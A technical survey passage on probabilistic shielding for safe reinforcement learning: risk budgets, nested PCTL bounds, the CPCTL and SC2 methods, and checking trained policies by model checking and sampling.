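| Classical | 0 (77.1%) | 0 (77.1%) | 0 (77.1%) |
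| Constructed from a log | 0.010 (79.2%) | 0.050 (84.8%) | 0.097 (90.8%) |
| Constructed, without memory | 0.009 (79.4%) | 0.044 (84.4%) | 0.155 (92.4%) |

The additive δ-shield did not change the risk at any bound, while the constructed shields always met the bound. The version that learns between episodes also met all three bounds in simulation, with risks of 0.010, 0.047 and 0.062. The original δ-shield acted just like the classical shield because each of the four models has a policy with no risk.

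In the larger drone task with a bound of 0.2, the classical shield allowed only 16% of the greedy agent's actions, while the constructed shield allowed 74% and reached a risk of exactly 0.2. The additive δ-shield did better, allowing 92% with a risk of 0.139. But in the smaller drone task, with the same agent and bound, its risk was 0.240, above the bound. Comparing risks can therefore work well on a particular model, but a designer has to check the result for each model.

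The pessimistic shield allowed almost nothing that the classical one blocked. The optimistic shield allowed nearly everything, and with it the greedy agent's risk in the larger drone task was 0.586 in simulation, almost three times the bound.

Constructed shields need a lot of data. Heck and colleagues used a million steps for each, although in most cases 40,000 were enough to come close to the final share of allowed actions. With the random agent in the smaller drone task, the constructed shield was no more permissive than the classical one, probably because a random agent rarely repeats a history. A shield that uses only the current state learns faster, and with a bound of 0.2 it raised the share from 72% to 81%. But in the corridor with a bound of 0.1, such a shield allowed only 2% of the greedy agent's actions, compared with 20% for the shield with memory.

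Running the shields takes little time. Even the version that keeps learning handled at least 700 decisions per second on a single processor core.

### Putting the budget into the state

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead let the agent itself decide how to allocate its risk. (*RECREG* used this method for comparison, calling it ProbShield.) They prove that their shield is safe and that it keeps the best safe policy available. This result at first seems to contradict the theorem by Heck and colleagues.

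Their shield adds a number q to each state, the risk budget, which is the probability of a crash that the agent may still incur from that point on. At the start, q equals the bound ν. At each step, the agent chooses a distribution d over actions and also declares a budget α(s′) for every possible next state s′. The declaration must meet two conditions:

Σ_a d(a) Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · α(s′) ≤ q,

α(s′) ≥ m(s′) for every s′.

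The first condition is that the average of the next states' budgets, weighted by the probabilities of those states, must not exceed the current budget. The second is that each next state's budget must be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state. A crash state has a minimum risk of 1, so its budget must be 1. After moving to the next state s′, the agent continues with the budget α(s′).

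The delivery robot starts with a budget of 0.05. It must declare 1 for "crash" and can declare 0 for "delivered" and "stalled", so the first condition becomes 0.1x ≤ 0.05. The shield then offers the two extreme solutions as actions, "slow" and the coin toss. An ordinary learning algorithm that maximises deliveries will pick the coin toss.

The proof of safety is by induction on the number of steps. Let w_n(s, q) be the probability that the agent crashes within n steps if it starts in a safe state s with budget q. For n = 0 this is 0, which is at most q. Suppose w_n never exceeds the budget. The probability of a crash within n + 1 steps is the average, over the next states, of the probability of a crash within n steps from there. Each of these probabilities is at most the budget declared for that state, and the declared budgets average at most q, so w_{n+1} is also at most q. Since the bound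 holds for every n, the probability of ever crashing is at most q.

The best safe policy remains available because, for any safe policy, we can declare its actual crash probability from each next state. These declarations meet the first condition because their average is the current crash probability, and the second because no policy can have less than the minimum risk. A declaration depends on the next state but not on the action that led there. If the policy's later behaviour depends on that action, we can first replace the policy with one that depends only on the time and the current state and has the same expected reward and risk.

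The exact minimum risks m(s′) often require too much computation, so the program uses upper bounds from the version of value iteration that approaches the true values from above and below. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues show that the resulting loss of reward goes to zero as the approximation improves, provided some policy has a risk strictly below ν.

They tested the shield with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on a data-streaming task, four grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states. The bounds ranged from 0.001 to 0.05, and the shielded agent stayed within them throughout training in every task. In the four grid worlds, it reached or nearly reached the maximum reward of 1. In two of them, where the agent has to cross a bridge or go around lava, it learned much more slowly than unshielded PPO, which went straight for the goal. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two common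 methods that learn to satisfy constraints, appeared to learn the limits but didn't optimise the reward in any task.

### Why this is consistent with the impossibility theorem

In the two-room example, the robot starts with a budget of 0.5 and must declare a budget for each room before chance picks one. To drive on with certainty in a room, it needs a budget of 1 there. It can declare 1 for east and 0 for west, or the reverse, and so drive on in only one of the rooms. To drive on in both, it would have to declare 1 for each, and the average of 1 would exceed its starting budget.

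The impossibility proof relies on two robots in the east room that the shield cannot tell apart but that would act differently in the west room. Under the budget rule, the robots make different declarations at the start, so the shield can treat them differently. The declarations don't have to be truthful, because the shield enforces them. A robot that declares 0 for the west room has to stop there, whatever its original policy was.

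The definitions in the two papers confirm this. The shield of Heck and colleagues receives only a history and a proposed distribution over actions, and it has to work for any policy of the original MDP. In Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' system, the actions include the declared budgets. In their related work, Heck and colleagues describe this method as training policies that account for their own safety budget. Heck and colleagues' theorem would apply again if a fixed rule, not the agent, set the budgets. For example, a rule that gives each room a budget of 0.5 lets the robot drive on with probability at most 0.5 in either room. This is the saturated shield with p = 0.5, and it blocks both of the safe policies that drive on for certain in one room. An agent that declares its own budgets in effect chooses p before the room is determined at random.

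The guarantees also differ slightly. Strong permissiveness lets every safe policy through unchanged, while Hamel-De le Court and colleagues guarantee that an agent can still earn the highest reward that any safe policy earns. Their guarantee is usually what matters when training a new agent. But a designer can't use their method directly to shield a finished agent, because that agent doesn't declare any budgets. Someone would have to add the declarations or retrain the agent.

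Other methods also track a budget without letting the agent divide it among outcomes. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) mentions Sauté RL, which stores the remaining budget in the state and uses it to reshape the agent's objective. *RECREG* fixes in advance how much risk each step may add. In the two-room example, it would always make the robot stop, because driving on from inside a room has a risk of 1, which is more than any single step is allowed. It therefore rules out both of the safe policies that use the whole bound.

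Dividing the budget is also the difficult part when the agent has no model of its environment. In *ProSh*, Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2026) replace the computed minimum risks with estimates that the agent learns, so the limit on risk during training depends on how accurate these estimates are. They prove that the agent can still use the best safe policy only for deterministic environments, where each action has a single outcome and the budget doesn't need dividing. For random environments, they suggested in an earlier version, *ProSh* (2025), that the agent could learn a separate function to guide how it divides risk among the next states.

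When the transition probabilities are known exactly, the budget method works for any LTL safety formula, through the usual product of the MDP and the formula's automaton. If they are unknown, the shield has to rely on estimates or on ranges that contain the true values with high confidence. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates, and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses ranges.

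### Shielding several steps at once

A more recent method looks further ahead without a model, but it doesn't enforce a bound. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, work with options, which are ready-made behaviours of several steps, such as driving to the next intersection. The agent learns to estimate the probability that an option o will finish safely from state s. The shield then changes the probability π(o | s) with which the agent picks the option to

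π⁺(o | s) = safe(s, o) · π(o | s) / Σ_{o′} safe(s, o′) · π(o′ | s),

where safe(s, o) is the estimated probability. Safer options become more likely, and an option that is certain to fail drops out.

They tested this in a simulated city where pedestrians block the shortest route at certain times. In one version, the agent's previous move repeats itself with probability 0.3, so it has to keep its distance. Compared with a similar shield that looks only one step ahead, the method reduced safety violations in this version by 98% when the estimates had been trained beforehand and by 75% when the agent learned them along the way. All the agents in this version learned to reach the goal almost optimally.

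The delivery robot shows why such a rule can't guarantee the 5% limit. If "fast" and "slow" count as options, they are safe with probabilities 0.9 and 1. For a robot that always picks "fast", the formula keeps the probability of "fast" at 0.9 · 1 / 0.9 = 1, so the crash probability stays at 0.1. Yet the rule changes the coin toss, which already meets the limit, by lowering the probability of "fast" from 0.5 to 0.45/0.95, or about 0.47. The rule therefore provides neither strong safety nor strong permissiveness. Longer options help the agent anticipate danger, but the shield still doesn't add up the risk from one option to the next.

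## What happens when one probability bound sits inside another?

A risk budget limits the probability of a crash over a whole run. An owner may also want to limit how often a robot gets into situations where a crash is likely, because someone then has to step in. PCTL can express this with a nested formula, in which one bound stands inside another:

P≥0.9(G P≥0.6(G ¬crash)).

It requires that, with probability at least 0.9, the robot always stays in states from which it remains safe with probability at least 0.6.

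### What nesting adds

Suppose two robots have no choices to make, and each crashes with probability 0.08. The faulty robot crashes when a part fails without warning on the road. The skidding robot hits ice on the road with probability 0.16 and then crashes half the time. No label marks the ice, so the two robots' paths carry the same labels with the same probabilities. Any formula without nesting therefore has the same truth value for both robots.

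Only the faulty robot satisfies the nested formula. It meets the inner bound at every moment unless it crashes, so its outer probability is 0.92. The skidding robot fails the inner bound as soon as it is on the ice, where it stays safe with probability only 0.5. Its outer probability is 0.84, which is too low for the outer bound.

Some nested formulas have no equivalent without nesting, as the two robots show. Ohlmann and colleagues state this as a theorem, but their proof has a gap, because on every chain it uses, the nested formula has the same truth value as its inner bound, which contains no nesting.

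The extra precision matters only for robots that crash with probability between 0.04 and 0.1. A robot that has fallen below the inner bound goes on to crash with probability above 0.4, so a robot that falls below it with probability above 0.1 crashes with probability above 0.04. Any robot that crashes with probability at most 0.04 therefore satisfies the nested formula. A crashed robot fails the inner bound, so any robot that satisfies the formula crashes with probability at most 0.1. An owner who can accept a plain 4% crash limit can enforce that and doesn't need nesting.

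### Whose policy does the inner bound refer to?

Once a robot has choices, "remains safe with probability at least 0.6" is ambiguous. Suppose a museum robot finishes its tour safely with probability 0.8. Otherwise it ends up in a crowded hall, where it can either stop safely or drive on and crash with probability 0.5. Whether the hall meets this inner bound depends on which policy the robot follows there.

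The hall fails under the universal reading because a policy that drives on is safe only with probability 0.5. Under the fixed-policy reading, the bound applies to the robot's own policy from the hall onward, so the hall fails if the robot drives on and passes if it stops. A third reading, which could be called the takeover reading, requires some other policy to be safe enough, such as that of a human who takes the controls. The hall then passes whatever the robot does, because the human could stop the robot. A crash state fails under all three readings.

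The table gives the probability that the robot always stays in states that meet the inner bound.

| What the robot does in the hall | Universal | Fixed-policy | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Stops | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

With an outer bound of 0.9, the robot that drives on satisfies the formula only under the takeover reading. The robot that stops satisfies it under the fixed-policy and takeover readings, but fails under the universal reading because that reading includes an action this robot would never take.

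In a state that fails the fixed-policy bound, the robot is likely to crash if left alone, so the formula limits how often it needs help. In a state that fails the takeover bound, help would probably come too late. An owner with a supervisor standing by probably wants the takeover reading.

In standard PCTL on an MDP, both bounds have the universal reading. The formula is false for the museum robot because the outer probability can be as low as 0.8. On the chain induced by one policy, both bounds have the fixed-policy reading.

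On an MDP, negation can express the takeover reading of the inner bound, because ¬P<0.6(G ¬crash) means that some policy is safe with probability at least 0.6. But the outer bound in P≥0.9(G ¬P<0.6(G ¬crash)) still covers every policy the robot might have. Negation doesn't help on an induced chain, because the chain doesn't include the human's alternatives. An owner therefore needs both the MDP and the induced chain to judge one particular robot under the takeover reading.

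### Labelling the recoverable states

The two models can be used one after the other:

1. On the MDP, compute m(s), the lowest crash probability that any policy can achieve from each state s.
2. Add the label "recoverable" to every state where 1 − m(s) is at least 0.6.
3. Build the chain induced by the robot's actual policy and check P≥0.9(G recoverable) on it.

For the museum robot, every state except the crash gets the label. The chain for driving on then gives a probability of 0.9, and the robot passes.

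The first step also produces a rescue policy. Kwiatkowska and Parker explain in *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* that a policy can minimise the probability of reaching a set of states by picking the action with the lowest value in each state.

The accuracy of the labels depends on the model of the human. If a supervisor can brake but not steer, the MDP for the first step should include braking as the only action. If the supervisor takes two time steps to react, a cautious designer can assume that the robot takes the worst possible actions during that delay.

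The labels don't depend on the robot's policy, so this method also makes it easy to find a good policy. The formula that remains after labelling has a single bound, so a model checker can compute the highest probability of G recoverable in the usual way. A shield with a risk budget can also enforce the bound by treating every state without the label as a crash.

### Finding a policy under the fixed-policy reading

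Under the fixed-policy reading, changing the policy also changes which states meet the inner bound. Suppose the museum robot drives on in the hall with probability x. It stays safe there with probability 1 − 0.5x, so the hall meets the inner bound when x is at most 0.8. At x = 0.8, the outer probability is 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.92. If x rises slightly above 0.8, the hall no longer meets the inner bound and the outer probability drops to 0.8. The linear program used to enforce several bounds on one policy can't handle this jump, because it relies on probabilities that change smoothly with the policy's choices.

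Kwiatkowska and Parker allow only one probability operator per formula in most of their tutorial, because finding policies for branching-time logics is harder. The added difficulty depends on which policies the designer allows.

| Policies allowed | Finding one that satisfies a PCTL formula |
|---|---|
| Deterministic, memoryless | NP-complete |
| Randomised, memoryless | NP-hard, solvable with polynomial memory |
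| Any finite amount of memory | undecidable, but a search finds a policy if one exists |
| Unlimited memory | undecidable, and no search method always succeeds |

*Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Baier, Größer and colleagues, 2004) proved that deciding whether some policy satisfies a PCTL formula is NP-hard. The problem is also in NP if policies must be deterministic and memoryless, since a proposed policy can be checked in polynomial time on the Markov chain it induces. But some formulas can only be satisfied by policies that use randomness or memory.

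There are infinitely many randomised memoryless policies, so a program can't try them all. Kučera and Stražovský, in *On the Controller Synthesis for Finite-State Markov Decision Processes*, instead translate the question into a statement about real numbers. The statement has a variable for the probability of each action in each state, and another, equal to 0 or 1, for whether each part of the formula is true in each state. The statement is true exactly when there are action probabilities that form a policy and truth values that are correct for that policy. For an "until", the statement includes the equations for the induced chain and requires their smallest solution, which is the true probability.

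An algorithm can decide such statements in exponential time, even if an opponent controls some of the states. The same technique can determine whether a policy exists that still works when the model's probabilities are off by up to a given amount, as long as the errors don't change which transitions are possible. This is useful because designers often estimate these probabilities from data.

Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2006), in *Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives*, give a reason to expect no much faster method. They construct an MDP and a formula that force three action probabilities x, y and z to satisfy

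xy = yz = zx = 1/2.

The three numbers must then be equal, so each is √(1/2), or about 0.707. This number is irrational, so a policy whose probabilities are all fractions can't satisfy the formula. Larger versions of the construction encode whether a sum of square roots is at most a given whole number, a problem whose exact complexity had long been open. If every bound in the formula is 0 or 1, the exact probabilities don't matter. A program then only has to guess which actions have positive probability, and deciding whether a suitable policy exists is NP-complete.

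### What the 2006 theorem proves

Brázdil and colleagues prove that when policies can use unlimited memory, no algorithm can decide, for every MDP and every PCTL formula, whether some policy satisfies the formula. The proof turns simple programs with two counters into MDPs, so that a policy's choices represent a run of the program. The policy stores a counter's value as the number of times it picks a certain action before moving on. After each pick, it can choose again with probability 1/2, so the stored value affects the probabilities of later events.

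The formula then has to check that the policy counts correctly. Suppose a counter should keep its value from one step to the next, and the policy stores V at the first step and U at the second. The construction contains an event with probability

1/8 + (3/8 + 2^(−V−6)) + (1/8 − 2^(−U−6)),

which equals 5/8 exactly when U = V. The formula requires a probability of exactly 5/8 at every step, so this bound stands inside a G that must hold with probability 1. The proof therefore uses a nested formula under the fixed-policy reading. A policy satisfies it only if the program has a run of the required kind, and no algorithm can decide whether such a run exists.

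The formulas combine labels with "and", "or" and four operators: F with probability exactly 5/8, F with probability 1, F with probability above 0, and G with probability 1. These are all ordinary PCTL, since "exactly 5/8" is short for "at least 5/8 and at most 5/8". The proof uses no deadlines or sums of probabilities. It covers both deterministic and randomised policies, because an extra part of the formula can forbid random choices. Brázdil and colleagues use 5/8 for convenience and note that in principle any probability strictly between 0 and 1 would do.

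Ohlmann and colleagues contradict themselves about this result. In their introduction, they call the problem undecidable for PCTL with history-dependent policies. In their review of earlier work, they list the problem for PCTL as unknown and say the known proofs cover only slightly richer logics, with deadlines or sums of probabilities. The 2006 proof supports the claim in their introduction. Kučera and Stražovský also describe the problem as highly undecidable for PCTL, and Chakraborty and Katoen (2015), in *On the Hardness of PCTL Satisfiability*, cite the theorem as a result about PCTL.

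A slight change to the construction shows that the problem stays undecidable when policies must have finite memory but there is no limit on its size. A program can still try each of these policies and check the finite Markov chain it produces. This search eventually finds a suitable policy if one exists, but otherwise runs forever. If policies may use infinite memory, the search can miss a suitable one, because some formulas require infinite memory.

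The problem is decidable for some restricted formulas. If a formula uses only F with probability 1, F with probability above 0, and G with probability 1, a program can decide in exponential time whether some deterministic history-dependent policy satisfies it. Song, Feng and Zhang proved that the problem is also decidable for co-safe formulas, even if policies may use their whole history. Co-safe formulas include requirements to reach a goal with at least a given probability.

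The 2006 theorem leaves open the case that matters most for safety constraints, the safety fragment of PCTL. This fragment excludes requirements that something must eventually happen, such as F with probability at least 5/8. It allows lower probability bounds on "next" and on the weak until W, with negation only in front of labels. Ohlmann and colleagues report that nobody knows whether the policy problem is decidable for this fragment, so they restrict it further.

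### Continuing PCTL

Their logic, continuing PCTL (CPCTL), has the grammar

Φ ::= a | ¬a | Φ ∧ Φ | P≥q(ψ)

ψ ::= Φ₁ W (Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂).

One policy determines all the probabilities in a formula. G Φ is the special case in which Φ₂ can never be true, so CPCTL can express the nested crash formula. It can also express any list of lower bounds on the probabilities of avoiding different dangers. It can't require a delivery with probability at least 0.75, because a delivery is a goal to reach. In reinforcement learning, the reward can encourage deliveries.

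CPCTL leaves out the safety fragment's "or", "next" and ordinary weak until. With the ordinary weak until, ¬fast W reset allows the robot to be fast already in the state where the reset happens. CPCTL's version requires the robot to still be slow in that state, because Φ₁ must hold there along with Φ₂.

Under these restrictions, each formula yields a simple condition on labels, called its literal projection. A state must meet this condition to satisfy the formula, unless the formula contains a trivial bound of 0. A policy that is certain to meet the condition at every step satisfies the whole formula, and the algorithm starts from states where such a policy exists. A policy can also satisfy the formula later, as long as it meets the condition until then, and the logic is named after this property. For the nested crash formula, the condition is ¬crash.

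This can fail with the operators that CPCTL leaves out. The formula P≥1(X a) imposes no condition on the current state's labels. "Or" causes a different problem, because a robot that shuttles between rooms a and b always satisfies a ∨ b but satisfies neither P≥1(G a) nor P≥1(G b). The ordinary weak until contains an implicit "or", since either of its two parts may hold in the current state.

### Profiles

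To find a policy, the algorithm records a set of profiles for each state, each describing what a policy can achieve from there. A profile contains a truth value for every state formula inside the specification and a probability for every path formula. The nested crash formula has two path formulas, so its profiles contain two probabilities, i for G ¬crash and o for always staying in states that meet the inner bound. The labels and these probabilities determine the truth values. A state can have several profiles because one policy may achieve a higher i and another a higher o.

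In an example adapted from Ohlmann and colleagues, a robot can take a bridge or a tunnel, and both bounds in the formula are 7/12. On the bridge, the robot crosses safely with probability 1/2 and otherwise slides onto a ledge, where it is equally likely to reach safety or crash. In the tunnel, it gets through with probability 2/3 and otherwise crashes. The bridge is safer overall because the robot avoids a crash there with probability 3/4.

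The extended Bellman operator updates the profiles in each state s. It picks a probability δ(a) for each action and a profile (i(s′), o(s′)) for each next state s′, and computes

i(s) = Σ_a δ(a) Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · i(s′), or 0 if s is a crash state,

o(s) = Σ_a δ(a) Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · o(s′), or 0 if i(s) is below 7/12.

It does this for every possible choice and keeps the profiles that no other profile matches or beats in every entry. (For a weak until that isn't a G, the probability becomes 1 as soon as Φ₁ and Φ₂ both hold.)

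The safe end states start with the profile (1, 1), because the robot can stay there forever without crashing. All other states start with (0, 0). In the first round, the tunnel has i = 2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 0 = 2/3. This is above 7/12, so o = 2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 0 = 2/3 as well. The ledge has i = 1/2, which is below 7/12, so its o is 0.

| State | Start values | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
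| Ledge | (0, 0) | (1/2, 0) | (1/2, 0) | (1/2, 0) |
| Bridge | (0, 0) | (1/2, 0) | (3/4, 1/2) | (3/4, 1/2) |
| Tunnel | (0, 0) | (2/3, 2/3) | (2/3, 2/3) | (2/3, 2/3) |
| Before the choice | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (2/3, 2/3) | (2/3, 2/3), (3/4, 1/2) and mixtures |

After the second round, the algorithm can stop and return "take the tunnel", since 2/3 is above 7/12. A third round would show that the robot can also mix the two routes. If the robot takes the bridge with probability x, then o is 2/3 − x/6, so the robot can take the bridge up to half the time.

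The formula therefore rules out always taking the bridge, the safer route. The bridge leads to the ledge half the time, which counts against the robot even when it gets off safely. The tunnel causes more crashes, but they come without warning. The formula makes sense if reaching the ledge is undesirable in itself, for example because an operator has to intervene. A plain bound is enough for an owner who cares only about crashes.

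The same thing happened when Ohlmann and colleagues tested the algorithm on a robot that crosses slippery ground on a 7 × 7 grid. The policy with the highest outer probability sent the robot through a corridor where it reached unsafe states more often on average, but high-risk states less often. On a second, 9 × 10 grid, the curve of achievable results was not convex, so averaging two achievable results could give one that no policy achieves.

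Ohlmann and colleagues prove that for each profile the algorithm finds, some policy achieves it. This policy uses the current profile as its memory and, on reaching a new state, switches to the profile chosen for that state. They also prove that the algorithm finds a suitable policy after finitely many rounds if some policy would satisfy the formula even with every bound slightly raised. If no policy satisfies the formula, the algorithm as written runs forever, so it leaves open whether the problem is decidable for CPCTL.

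### SC2

The algorithm looks for any policy that satisfies the formula, but a learning agent should also earn as much reward as possible. *SC2*, by Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, turns the profiles into a shield and extends the method in which an agent divides its risk budget among the possible next states. The agent's state now includes a whole profile, as a promise about what its policy will achieve from there.

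At each step, the agent chooses a probability δ(a) for each action and declares a new profile for every next state that each action can lead to. The declared profiles must be achievable, which a program checks against sets computed in advance. For each path formula that is still undecided, the current promise ν must also satisfy

ν ≤ Σ_a δ(a) Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · ν(a, s′),

where ν(a, s′) is the probability declared for the next state s′ after action a. After the move, the agent has to keep the promise it declared for the state it reached.

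Suppose the museum robot starts with an outer promise of 0.9. If it declares (0.6, 0.6) for the hall and (1, 1) for a tour without trouble, the average outer promise is 0.92, which meets the required 0.9. In the hall, it must then keep the inner promise of 0.6, so it may drive on with probability up to 0.8. To drive on every time, it would have to declare an inner probability of 0.5. The hall would then fail the inner bound, and the average outer promise would drop to 0.8, below the required 0.9.

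Like the proof for risk budgets, the safety proof uses induction on the number of steps, but it must cover inner formulas before outer ones. A mixture of permitted choices still keeps every promise, so the proof also applies to the random policies an agent uses while exploring. In the implementation, PPO proposes a choice, and the shield moves that choice towards one already known to be safe until the conditions are met. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the best policy satisfying the formula remains available if the program uses the complete set of achievable profiles.

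Here, safety during training means that every policy the agent uses satisfies the formula, though the agent may still enter an unsafe state. The guarantee holds only if the model is correct, because the program needs the transition probabilities to compute the profiles.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested SC2 with the formulas

P≥0.5(G P≥0.6(G ¬unsafe)) and P≥0.9(G P≥0.6(G ¬unsafe)).

They suggest that a human might take over in states that fail the inner bound. But their inner bound is evaluated under the agent's fixed policy, so it measures how safe the agent would be if it carried on by itself. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee that a human could still prevent an accident.

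The tests used four environments. In the media-streaming task, the agent fills a buffer of 20 packets at a fast or slow rate. It loses a point whenever the buffer is empty, and its state becomes unsafe once it has used the fast rate for more than half of the episode's steps. In a 15 × 15 grid, an agent that sometimes moves in an unintended direction must reach coloured regions without stepping on bombs. The other two were versions of Pac-Man with one ghost, on grids of 8 × 10 and 15 × 19 cells. The larger version had more than 100,000 states, even after the program left out the coins, which don't affect safety.

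The results are reward curves for the two formulas, averaged over five random seeds for the larger Pac-Man and three for each of the other environments. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues didn't compare SC2 with an unshielded agent or another shield, and didn't report how often agents entered unsafe states. They rely on the proof for safety, so the curves mainly show that an agent can learn under the shield and how its reward changes when the outer bound rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

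A comparison with a plain crash limit would be especially useful. By the same calculation as for the 4% limit, a shield that keeps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state at or below 20% satisfies the formula with 0.5, and one that keeps it at or below 4% satisfies the formula with 0.9. The existing budget method can enforce both limits, and running it on the same four environments would show how much more reward an agent can earn with the nested formula.

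## How is a constraint checked against what an agent does?

The guarantee for SC2 depends on the model being correct and on the shield restricting the agent's actions. An owner who buys a finished agent, or who doubts the model, has to check the agent itself. The owner can compute the probability of a violation on the Markov chain that the trained policy induces, estimate that probability from many sampled runs, or monitor a single run for violations as it happens.

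| Statement | Induced chain | Many sampled runs | One run |
|---|---|---|---|
| This policy crashes within 100 steps with probability at most 0.05 | settles it | settle it with a stated confidence, unless the probability is very close to 0.05 | cannot settle it |
| This policy ever crashes with probability at most 0.05 | settles it | can refute it, but confirm it only if every run ends | cannot settle it |
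| This policy satisfies a nested formula (fixed-policy reading) | settles it | need a simulator that can start in any state | cannot settle it |
| Every policy crashes with probability at most 0.05 | can refute it | can refute it | cannot settle it |

### Computing the answer for a trained policy

A trained policy is usually a neural network, with no explicit description of the Markov chain it induces. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, build this chain with a program that feeds the initial state to the network and reads off the probability of each action. The program adds every action with a positive probability, along with every state those actions can lead to, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more.

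The program then averages over the actions in the usual way to get the induced chain. Storm, a model checker similar to PRISM, evaluates the PCTL formula on this chain.

The program uses only the network's outputs, so it works for networks of any size. Gross and Spieker tested it on policies trained with PPO in three simple games.

| Game and event | Trained policy | Most probable actions only | Bound over all policies | States | Time |
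|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crosses the road safely | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 496 | 11 s |
| Crazy Climber: hits a falling object | 1 | 0 | 1 | 40,960 | 1,313 s |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1 | 15,625 | 1,325 s |

An earlier version of the method simplified each policy so that it always took its most probable action. In Crazy Climber, the simplified policy never hits an object, but the original policy is certain to hit one eventually. A tester who checks a simplified policy may therefore approve an original policy that is dangerous.

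Nearly all the time went into building the chains. In all three games, the trained policy could reach every state of the MDP, so building only the reachable part saved no states. A deterministic policy usually reaches fewer states. In Crazy Climber, the simplified policy reached 8,192 states, and the whole check took 146 seconds.

The method needs a known model with finitely many states and a policy without memory. It can then decide any PCTL formula, including nested ones, under the fixed-policy reading. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) later applied it to policies that run on quantum hardware. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) removes one input at a time from a treatment policy and checks the chain again, to measure how much the patient's survival probability depends on that input. *COOL-MC* (2026),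 a paper on policies for ordering blood platelets, adds labels that describe the policy's own behaviour, so formulas can refer to that behaviour as well as the state of the stock.

The result of such a check covers one frozen policy, and editing the policy's weights can change it. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had language models write the weights of small policy networks without training, and checked each network with the model checker Storm. In one task, a taxi had to complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger while it had less than 4 units of fuel. In one run, the first network met this requirement with probability 1, although it picked an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. The language model then edited the weights to match a list of optimal actions for the same requirement. This raised the share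 to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. Another round of edits, this time with feedback from the model checker, restored the probability to 1.

The result also applies only to the model that was checked. Gross took six networks that completed two taxi jobs with probability 1 and checked them on a version with three jobs. Four completed all three jobs with probability 1, and the other two did so with probability 0. The third job involves states that the two-job version never reaches, so the first check could not have revealed these failures.

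The check takes 22 minutes for Avoidance, which is practical for a finished agent but not after each of thousands of training updates.

### How many runs are enough?

Sampling needs no model and also works for policies with memory. The tester runs the agent n times with its policy fixed and counts the share of runs that crash. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average is likely to be from the true probability. The estimate is within ε of the truth with confidence 1 − δ if

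n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 0.01 at 95% confidence, this gives 18,445 runs. The number doesn't depend on the size of the system, but halving the error takes four times as many runs.

Fewer runs are enough to show that crashes are rare, if none occurs. If the true crash rate were 0.001 or more, the probability of n clean runs in a row would be at most 0.999ⁿ. This falls below 0.05 at n = 2,995, so that many clean runs show at 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001. If one run does crash, the tester can't restart the count, because with enough attempts even a bad agent will produce a clean series.

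Both calculations assume that the runs are independent and that test conditions match deployment. A policy close to the limit is also hard to judge. With a crash limit of 0.05 and an error of 0.01, a tester can approve a robot only if its estimated crash probability is at most 0.04. The coin-toss policy crashes with probability exactly 0.05 and meets the limit, but no number of runs can reliably show this, because a robot with a crash probability slightly above 0.05 would produce almost the same data.

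### Unlimited runs and nested bounds

A tester has to stop each run eventually. Finite runs can test "no crash within 1,000 steps", but they can't establish "never crash", because a robot that has been safe for 1,000 steps may still crash later. Suppose a robot crashes with probability one in ten million at each step. It would pass a test that requires 2,995 crash-free runs of 1,000 steps with probability 0.74, but if it kept driving forever, it would crash with probability 1.

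Nested formulas cause a different problem. A run satisfies G P≥0.6(G≤100 ¬crash) if, in every state along the run, the probability of avoiding a crash over the next 100 steps is at least 0.6. To check this, the tester needs a separate batch of runs from each state and a simulator that can start from any of them. With 18,445 outer runs of 100 steps and 18,445 inner runs per step, this comes to about 34 billion runs.

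Even that is not enough, because each inner test is wrong up to 5% of the time, and a run with 100 such tests will often contain a mistake. Reducing the chance of error to 0.05% per test more than doubles the number of inner runs, to 41,471. In a small system, the tester can save most of this work by storing the result for each state. But sampling still cannot decide a state where the true probability is exactly 0.6, and a mistake there can change the result for every run that passes through it.

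### Why goals without a deadline are hard to learn

Unlimited runs also make it hard to find a good policy from samples. A learning algorithm has a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee if a number of samples fixed in advance ensures that, with high probability, its policy is nearly as good as the best one. That number may depend on the size of the MDP and the desired accuracy, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. An LTL formula has a finite horizon if a fixed number of steps always decides whether it is true. Yang, Littman and Carbin proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) that a PAC guarantee is possible for every LTL formula with a finite horizon and for no others. F goal and G ¬crash have infinite horizons, so no algorithm can have this guarantee for either.

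Two small MDPs show why. A robot chooses once between a left and a right room and then waits. At each step, a door opens with a small probability p. In one MDP, the left room's door leads to the goal and the right room's door leads to a trap. In the other, the goal and the trap are swapped. In both, the best policy reaches the goal with probability 1, and a robot that chooses the wrong room never reaches it.

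Suppose an algorithm must return a policy after at most N steps. If p is far smaller than 1/N, the robot will almost certainly see no door open in that time. The algorithm then has the same data in both MDPs, so its choice is wrong at least half the time in one of them. This argument works for every N, because p can be arbitrarily small.

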